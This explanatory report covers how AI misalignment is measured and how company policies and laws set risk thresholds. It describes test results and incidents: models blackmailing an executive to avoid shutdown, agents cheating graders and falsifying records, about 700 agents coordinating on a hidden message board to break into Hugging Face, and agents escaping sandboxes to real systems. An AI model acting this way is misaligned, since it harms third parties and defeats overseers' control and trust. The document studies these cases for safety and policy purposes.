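A rival account, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), holds that narrow fine-tuning erodes the good behaviour that earlier training instilled. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got about as much misalignment from a version of GPT-4o without safety training as from one with it. Erosion may still play a part, though, because when they used reinforcement learning instead, models without safety training became considerably more misaligned than models with it.

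The misalignment was surprisingly easy to correct in this case. Training Wang and colleagues' insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Other methods have done less well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that adjusting the misaligned Llama model's activations towards honesty only cut its rate from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%.

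### Role-play or conviction

If a model is only playing a villain, its hostility might end with the conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues tested how deeply adopting a persona changes a model. They trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations, with false statements scoring 0 on average and true ones 1. Then they trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Charles Darwin and checked how it represented false beliefs from their times.

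Ordinary role-play training changed the model's answers but moved the false beliefs only 0.05 towards true. Emergent misalignment moved false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree.", the role-playing model maintained its false claims 14% of the time, and the misaligned model 56%.

Emergent misalignment therefore seems to go deeper than ordinary role-play. But a more thorough kind of character training, also based on historical figures, produced a model that stood by its claims 62% of the time, though its probe score moved by only 0.12. A tester who looked only at how often each model stood by its claims would have judged this one the most convinced of the three. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may detect how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true.

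Role-play can still do real damage once a model has tools. If an agent with access to a company's payments plays a thief, it moves real money. Knowing whether a model is role-playing can help predict whether the behaviour will continue when the prompt changes.

Asking the model about itself doesn't settle the matter either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned the same model on six kinds of bad examples. They asked each version whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one, and separately gave it 350 questions ten times each:

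| Training examples | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |

Half the models described themselves as aligned every time, including the one that gave harmful answers to the most questions. A threshold based on models' self-descriptions would have passed all three. When shown one of its own harmful answers next to a substitute, the insecure-code model identified its own only 14% of the time.

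### Hostility as a warning sign

Hostility in a model is cause for serious alarm only when the model can also do harm. If a model that could take over a well-protected computer kept trying to hurt people, its developer would have good reason to stop using it at once. The same hostility in a small model with no tools would be unpleasant but not very dangerous.

The absence of hostility is much less informative. Wang and colleagues also studied a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. A friendly model also may not stay friendly. Vetter and colleagues made one misaligned with only 5,400 examples, and anyone can do the same to a model with downloadable weights.

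Hostile answers are still a good reason to look for a fault in the training, because they are easy to check for and a normal model gives almost none. Developers may be able to find the fault earlier by looking inside the model. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic-persona feature became more active with only 5% bad examples, while misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

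A model that has stopped giving hostile answers may still be dangerous. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which emergent misalignment arose under realistic training conditions. Standard alignment training made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A company that trains a model only until the hostile answers stop may lose the warning sign without fixing the behaviour. It would also have to test the model on tasks where it can act.

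## How often do current models act on goals nobody gave them?

When a company tests a model on tasks that let it act, the rate of misbehavior depends as much on the tasks as on the model. Suppose a model never misbehaves on ordinary tasks but does so in 40% of tasks where its goal conflicts with a rule. Its overall rate would be 20% if half the test tasks contained such a conflict, but 0.4% if only one in a hundred did.

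*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* lists other faults of simple rates. Testers often ask a model what it would do instead of letting it act. Testers who count only the bad cases can also miss harm that comes from a model having too little of some tendency.

### Too little and too much

The paper's alternative is to place a model on a scale for each propensity and work out which part of the scale suits each task. In its example, someone offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, $15 against $10 and $5. An overcautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the long shot, so only models in a band between the two choose correctly. The formula for that band is

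success probability = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's level of risk aversion, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band. The number a sets how steeply success falls off near the limits, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. In the example, the limits are −3 and 1. With a at 1.65 and A at 1.075, the formula gives:

| Model's risk aversion | Chance of choosing correctly |
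|---|---|
| −5 (very reckless) | 4% |
| −3 | 54% |
| −1 | 100% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 3 (very cautious) | 4% |

For an ability, the upper limit is infinite. The last factor then equals 1, and what remains is the formula behind Epoch's index.

The researchers tested twelve models on four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, extraversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They wrote roughly 250 multiple-choice questions for each propensity, easy enough that skill would hardly matter, and instructed the models to adopt seven different levels of it. The measured level followed the instructions closely (a correlation of at least 0.9) in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Most of the other 11 involved extraversion.

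They then tested whether propensities help to predict behaviour on other tasks. They used 360 questions, half of which could not be answered from the text supplied. For models told to be neutral, a program given only the abilities each question required ranked a random success above a random failure about 67% of the time. This rose to about 69% when the program was also given a measure of how strongly each question encouraged guessing. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensities improved the forecasts by 1.9 percentage points when the benchmark was new to the program, and hardly at all otherwise.

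That gain is small and concerns right answers rather than harm. The researchers also assigned most of the tendencies themselves, so the experiment can't show how often a model has a tendency that nobody wanted.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities and 8,376 questions. The propensities include the need for power, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which are closer to what people fear. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and GPT-5.1 judged which levels of a propensity would lead to the right answer on each. The range it chose was within one level of the intended range at both ends for 83% of the questions, but matched exactly for only 31%, and for only 6% of those on psychopathy.

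Nobody has published results for any model on the battery, and some of the material is crude. In one example from the scoring guide, an AI anaesthetist must choose between sharing a patient's heart rate with the surgeon and letting the patient die. A power-seeking model could easily pick the acceptable answer.

### The blackmail test

The best-known test for harmful goals gives the model tools instead of a questionnaire. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email and gave them a harmless business goal. In the main scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair.

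Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Lynch and colleagues also separated two possible causes, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the firm's new plans. Either alone could produce harmful behaviour. A model that blackmails someone because the firm has dropped the goal it assigned is pursuing that goal too far, but if the model does so only to avoid replacement, staying switched on looks more like a goal of its own.

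All of these models are old, and later work has shown that training can remove such behaviour from a test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training them directly on cases like those in the test also improved their test scores, but not their results in separate audits. A company could therefore meet a limit on one well-known test without making its model safer elsewhere.

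More recent models still try to cheat on hard tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. *Landmark new METR report*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes its finding that the agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on METR's hardest tasks. 80,000 Hours blames training that rewards models for convincing people they have solved a problem.

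METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also summarises its conclusion that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. This is a judgment about what could happen, not a count of cases. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra showed that cheating varies a lot between models.

### Do contrived tests predict real conduct?

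Critics of the blackmail test think it leaves the model too few options. A human employee could call a lawyer or argue with the board, but the model has only an inbox, a deadline and an embarrassing secret it can use. The scenario also reads like the start of a thriller, and a system that learned from millions of stories may continue the plot. If so, the 96% blackmail rate partly reflects how strongly the scenario suggests blackmail as the next step.

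People who run such tests reply that they have to provoke rare behaviour to study it, as engineers crash cars on purpose. That is a good reason to run the tests, but forecasting how often models will misbehave in actual use also requires an estimate of how often comparable situations arise. Nobody has a good estimate of that, but suppose they arise in one agent session in a million, and a company runs a billion sessions a year. A model that misbehaves in 96% of such cases would do so 960 times a year, and one that misbehaves in 1% of them would do so ten times.

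Bengio and colleagues raised models' growing ability to recognise tests as a problem for capability tests, but it can distort tests of conduct too. Lynch and colleagues roughly measured the effect by telling Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the scenario was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. The runs may have differed in other ways, and a model's statement isn't proof of what it believed. Still, the gap is large enough that a low rate of misconduct isn't reassuring when the model recognises the test.

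Tests can miss failures that appear in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that the company gave to some of its staff. They saw new kinds of failure that earlier tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. One reason for such failures is that a persistent model takes more actions, and so has more chances to take a bad one.

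### The Hugging Face break-in

The most detailed evidence of real misconduct comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and intended each agent to work alone on its own task. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents shared an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both safety organisations.

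This is hard to turn into a rate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority attacked Hugging Face, at most 3.5% if there were 20,000. But of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in. Testing the agents one at a time would have produced neither figure, because most of those that joined did so after finding the others.

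Wijk and colleagues also had an AI system read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak and list their apparent motives. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the program that graded the task, or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To get shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
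| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

This evidence suggests that most agents were trying to pass their test, and took that assigned goal too far. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a set of 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An agent with a solvable task had much less reason to look for a way to cheat. The agents also wrongly assumed that a grader would check how they had found their answers, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

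Assigned goals don't explain everything, though. Some agents risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. Many had little to lose because they believed they had already spoiled their chances. But one agent agreed to stop early after others pressed it to, even though it had a very large budget left. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped considering their own task and looked for whatever might be useful to the group. It believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work together. Helping the group therefore looks like a goal that training instilled by accident. That goal is fairly harmless in itself, but it became dangerous because the group was breaking into another company.

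The table of motives may be unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol made the classifications, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check them in detail. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that a model's written reasoning can also misrepresent its motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune that the company had designed its training to make such concealment less likely.

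The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. Most carried on, in one case because the task seemed impossible and other agents were already doing it. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. They found little sign that the agents aimed to deceive people. At least 20% of the agents were interested in falsifying the record of their actions, but apparently to fool the automatic grader.

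OpenAI names four causes: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It now rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and trains them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, argues that the company is wrong to treat the problem as mostly ordinary. The four causes are ordinary, but that isn't reassuring, because any company that trains agents for reward could run into them.

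The agents in this incident also knew they were being tested and reasoned at length about how the grader worked, which led them to break more rules. Recognising a test can therefore raise or lower the measured rate of rule-breaking, depending on whether the model expects the test to reward a correct answer or good conduct.

### The September pause

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't do this. The company stopped the training run and then paused all training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until 1 October.

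The monitoring worked much better than in July. An alert went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones, but it won't restart the run. The training already penalised escapes of this kind, and OpenAI plans to begin a new run with more alignment training.

This also looks like an assigned goal pursued too far. The agent's job was to find information, it had already tried and failed to reach a search engine, and a chatbot is another place to look things up. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agent sought internet access for any other purpose. OpenAI could be more certain if it gave the same model a task that needs no outside information, left a similar gap open, and checked whether the model still uses it.

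Other cases from that summer are harder to classify. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents searching federal websites did more than anyone had asked. One group found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Publishing information doesn't obviously help an agent whose job is to collect it. The agents may have misunderstood the task, used the posts to store notes, or followed a habit from training, but the public account gives too little detail to tell. The evaluation group Transluce also said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

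Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had got out of the test environment and reached real systems, 北京商报 reports, or about one per 47,000 runs. But all three happened because somebody had set up the isolation wrongly, and most of the other runs presumably offered no such opening, so the rate can't show how often Claude would leave if it could. A model told to attack a practice network may also have mistaken the real servers for part of the exercise, in which case it had no goal of its own. Meta disclosed a similar case in August, also after a testing company's mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office.

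Agents overreach fairly often when they have a very hard task and a way to cheat. Clear cases of a model pursuing an outcome unrelated to its task are much rarer. The best candidate for such a case in these incidents is an agent's willingness to help other agents at the expense of its own work.

### What rate could serve as a threshold?

Developers can't delay action until they know each agent's motive, so a threshold should be based on what agents do. It could count every attempt to get into systems outside the task, evade monitoring or falsify records, including failed attempts, because otherwise a clumsy model would look well behaved. The motive would then help developers choose a remedy.

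A test has to resemble the conditions in which agents have gone wrong. Some tasks should be impossible, with an honest way to give up. The test should also include an apparent way out that leads only to a decoy. Agents should run for as long as customers or staff would let them, and some should be able to find one another. The scenarios would have to be new each time, since developers can train a model to pass a familiar test.

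Testers should also measure the rate with and without the usual safeguards. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. If a model attempted a break-in in 1% of runs without these safeguards, it might do so in 0.01% with them, which is still 100 attempts in a million runs. The higher rate applies to internal research if researchers work without the safeguards, as they did in July.

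A rate per run also has to allow for the number of agents. Suppose a company launches 50,000 at once, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking out. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 99%

If that agent can recruit others, it may do far more damage than we would expect from the rate for a single agent. To keep the chance of any breakout to 1%, the rate would have to be about one in five million. To show that with 95% confidence, testers would need about 15 million clean runs that resemble real use.

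No company can test that much before every release, so a measured rate is more useful for rejecting a model than for approving it. Ten attempted break-ins in 1,000 realistic runs would be ample reason not to let a model work unsupervised, while none in 1,000 would justify only a limited trial under close monitoring. The company might sensibly stop the trial and investigate after a single confirmed attempt. OpenAI did roughly this in September, and since August it has required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

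A limit of one incident gives a company a reason not to look hard for incidents. OpenAI estimates that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Anyone enforcing such a limit would have to check how much of its agents' activity a company monitors, as well as how many incidents it reports.

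## Which properties do company rules and laws act on?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy on when a model needs stronger precautions. All three policies start from the model's capabilities. They also cover automated AI research and, to some extent, misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend.

Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. In December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as the newest. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the company's systems. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

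### Weapons and hacking

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. For this threshold, Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

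At the lower threshold, Anthropic filters the model's inputs and outputs, vets users who want exemptions, pays outsiders to find ways around the filters, and guards the weights against theft. At the higher threshold, it applies protections at least as strong to more kinds of use and tells policymakers about the most worrying routes to an attack.

OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three capabilities: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, which is why OpenAI restricted its own staff's work on Astra. Google DeepMind's rules cover similar weapons and hacking skills, and add the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a harmful scale. Its early-warning tests should flag a model before it reaches a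 critical level.

Hacking is not among Anthropic's thresholds. A model with Astra's skills would therefore cross a threshold at OpenAI, but at Anthropic those skills would count only if they also made it capable of sabotage or of automating research.

Anthropic's policy doesn't fix the tests in advance either. The company stopped doing that in 2024, arguing that predefined tests may miss new risks or be stricter than necessary. It now bases its case on the best evidence available at the time. This is sensible while testing methods change every few months, but it means two teams could disagree about whether the same results show that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what makes a good risk assessment.

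### Automated AI research

A model can reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research in two ways. The first is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to accelerate dramatically, meaning that Anthropic sees or expects capabilities to improve at both twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation is largely responsible, and further acceleration must seem likely.

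Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If better methods and more computing power together normally have the same effect as a ninefold increase in compute each year, the doubled rate is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

In July, Anthropic decided that a steady overall pace of progress would not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. If AI tools tripled the speed of research while a chip shortage cut it to a third, progress would continue at its old rate and the model would not cross the threshold. If the shortage then ended, progress could triple at once. The policy partly covers this case because it also counts acceleration that the company expects.

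A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it is as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it fully automates research or produces the fivefold acceleration that Anterola and colleagues used for their common threshold. Google DeepMind has one threshold for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and another for a model that could replace any of the company's AI research teams at a similar cost.

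It is hard to tell when a model has reached any of these levels. Anterola and colleagues' figure for Mythos Preview, 2.66 times the earlier trend, is more than double, so whether the model meets Anthropic's threshold depends largely on what caused the increase and whether it will last. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like, so it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

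### Misalignment thresholds that don't measure goals

Anthropic also has a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". Despite the name, a model can reach it without showing any sign of a bad goal. People must rely on the model heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and it must have moderate ability to act on its own and conceal what it is doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the model could carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raised the odds of a global catastrophe, if something directed it towards that end.

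This is a threshold on capability and affordance. Anthropic expects it to apply first to models used widely inside AI companies, where the models could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. Propensity matters later, when the developer has to argue that the model won't commit sabotage. At first, the developer can simply argue that the model isn't able to. For more capable models, the developer will probably need evidence from monitoring and from tests of whether the model tends to deceive people.

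Google DeepMind similarly sets a threshold for "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first level if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out it seriously undermining human control. The company proposes automatically monitoring the model's written reasoning at this level, but that would no longer be enough at the second level. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework listed undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming on tests as research topics, but set no thresholds for them.

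These rules don't require developers to find out what a model wants, which is difficult. They also cover a model that behaves well in tests because it is waiting for an opportunity, as long as testers notice how capable it is. But a model with no tendency to sabotage would cross the threshold along with one that had a strong tendency, if both had the same skills and access. The difference would matter only in the developer's argument about safety.

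### Promises to pause

In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if adequate protections weren't ready before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet that industry-wide standard alone. It argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the world may be less safe.

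In two cases, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses its automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless competitor, where a pause would probably hurt the company most and help everyone else most.

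Anthropic can also pause when the policy doesn't require it. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

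| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as who decides and who audits | 20% | 75% |

The low scores partly reflect how new the field is. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, which may differ from what those companies do, and many of the scores depend on judgment. The grades also predate Anthropic's rewrite. But some of the gaps have little to do with immature science, since seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal auditing, which banks have done for decades.

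Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", which is too vague for anyone to show that a company broke its promise. Every company also scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, so outsiders can't check whether its capability thresholds are low enough.

### Compute decides who has to comply

Laws have made some of these promises enforceable for the models they cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

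California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Developers of these models must publish and follow a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. Illinois has also passed a law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

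The EU presumes that a model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, but California doesn't count it as a frontier model, because its threshold is higher. A company that has trained even one model above California's threshold remains a frontier developer, but some duties apply only to its models above that threshold.

Compute works reasonably well for deciding which developers must do the paperwork, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do, so both Europe and California turn to capabilities for the next step. California requires large developers to explain how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the thresholds. A developer that breaks its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. As Stelling and colleagues point out, it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a vague framework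 is harder to violate than a precise one.

Europe's rules are more specific. Developers can show that they comply by signing the code of practice, whose safety chapter covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. Signatories must consider a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances as sources of risk, and sort each risk into tiers. They must define the tiers by capabilities and may also include propensities. A company could therefore investigate whether a model seeks power, as the code expects, without setting a level of power-seeking at which it would stop.

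CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that Europe also covers wider social harms, such as violations of rights. American bills concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and most also cover loss of control over AI.

### Deception and loss of control

A model's conduct matters most in the American laws after something has gone wrong. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The definition includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury. It also includes a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

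The break-in at Hugging Face might not have met this definition. Nobody was hurt, so it wouldn't qualify as loss of control. The agents were taking part in a hacking test, and Wijk and colleagues found little sign that they aimed to deceive people. OpenAI could argue that the attempts to fool an automatic grader were neither deception of the developer nor evidence of a higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer might argue the opposite, but the definition is poor because it leaves room for doubt about the clearest case so far of AI agents attacking a company without being asked.

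New York's legislature had passed a broader test in June 2025. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That is close to a legal definition of acting on an unassigned goal. The condition about critical harm would exclude most trivial behaviour, such as an agent tidying a folder unasked. The governor's amendments then remodelled the act on California's, though New York's reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours.

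The federal FRONTIER Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would go further than California on this point. Its July 2026 version counts a loss of control as a critical incident even if nobody is injured. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about that version, notes that three of its four kinds of incident require no harm. But the government's power to stop a model would be much narrower than its right to be told about incidents. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) limits emergency orders to an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

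### The bills before Congress

On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the FRONTIER Act with two other major proposals. None of the three is law. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act covers models above 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as a company's spending grows. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would judge whether precautions were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and would have to tell the government about any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. A provisional order to stop a model would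 last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, after which the government would need a new finding to renew it.

Trahan's office describes a power to raise the compute and spending figures by regulation, but not to lower them. For compute, regulators need the power to lower the figure instead, since training keeps getting more efficient. The November revision dropped the bill's override of state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

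Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verifiers. The approval requirement would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The draft is also the first to address the speed of progress directly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, could limit how fast companies increase capabilities or the inputs to AI development. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

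In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people. Any such limit would need an agreed way to measure the speed of progress, and none exists yet.

The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. This could cover accidents and goals nobody assigned, so a victim might not need to prove which caused the harm. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. The exception is an emergency power to halt models, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) reserves for "a serious and immediate danger".

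### What triggers each rule

| Rule | Capability | Unpredictability | Unassigned goals or hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Help with weapons; automated research | No threshold | Threshold on ability and access needed for sabotage; propensity is evidence in the safety argument |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025, under revision) | Help with weapons; hacking; self-improvement | No threshold | Research topics only |
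| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Help with weapons; hacking; manipulation; AI research | No threshold | Threshold on ability to evade oversight |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 10²⁵ operations, then capability tiers | Unreliability is one of the propensities to consider | Propensities to consider, optional in the tiers |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, then the company's own thresholds | No threshold | Reports after deception or a harmful loss of control |
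| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | No threshold | Reports after an incident, as in California |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed; July text) | 10²⁶ operations, then outside verification | No threshold | Reports after deception or loss of control, even without harm |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Approval before release | Depends on the approval tests | Depends on the approval tests |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Safety standards before use; limits on growth | Liability for unintended actions | Liability for unintended actions; required human oversight |

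Capability is the property that most often triggers rules before a model's release, and compute can trigger them even before training. Lawmakers have a good practical reason to rely on capability, since a company will find it harder to dispute a test result than a regulator's account of its model's goals.

Incidents also give regulators something concrete to act on, which probably explains why the American laws deal with deception and loss of control mainly through incident reports. These reports are useful for the next model and can expose a fault while it is still small, but they don't protect against a first incident that nobody can reverse. Company rules address this risk better because the thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind apply once sabotage or escape from oversight becomes possible.

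Company rules and laws hardly mention hostility. The closest they come is in the American definitions of catastrophic risk, which include conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A prosecutor who charges a person with murder normally has to prove intent, and it isn't clear what would take its place for a model. If a court required an equivalent, it would have to decide whether the model has goals of its own, a question the rest of the law avoids.

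No rule stops a model on the grounds that experts failed to foresee what it could do. Companies also promise little effort to look for previously unknown risks. Most of the company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored near zero on such commitments, because they concentrate on familiar categories such as weapons and hacking.

OpenAI's monitoring rules from August are a partial exception. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," Pachocki said when the company announced them, according to Constantin. The rules require monitoring of reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as Sol, regardless of which dangerous skills tests have found. The monitoring won't prevent unexpected behavior, but it is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

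## Would a threshold that combines the properties work better?

A rule based on capability treats an obedient model and a treacherous one alike, and a rule based only on goals would stop a model too weak to hurt anyone. Combining the properties might avoid both mistakes. A simple formula shows how they interact when a system does harm of its own accord:

expected harm = chance it acts harmfully × chance it succeeds × severity

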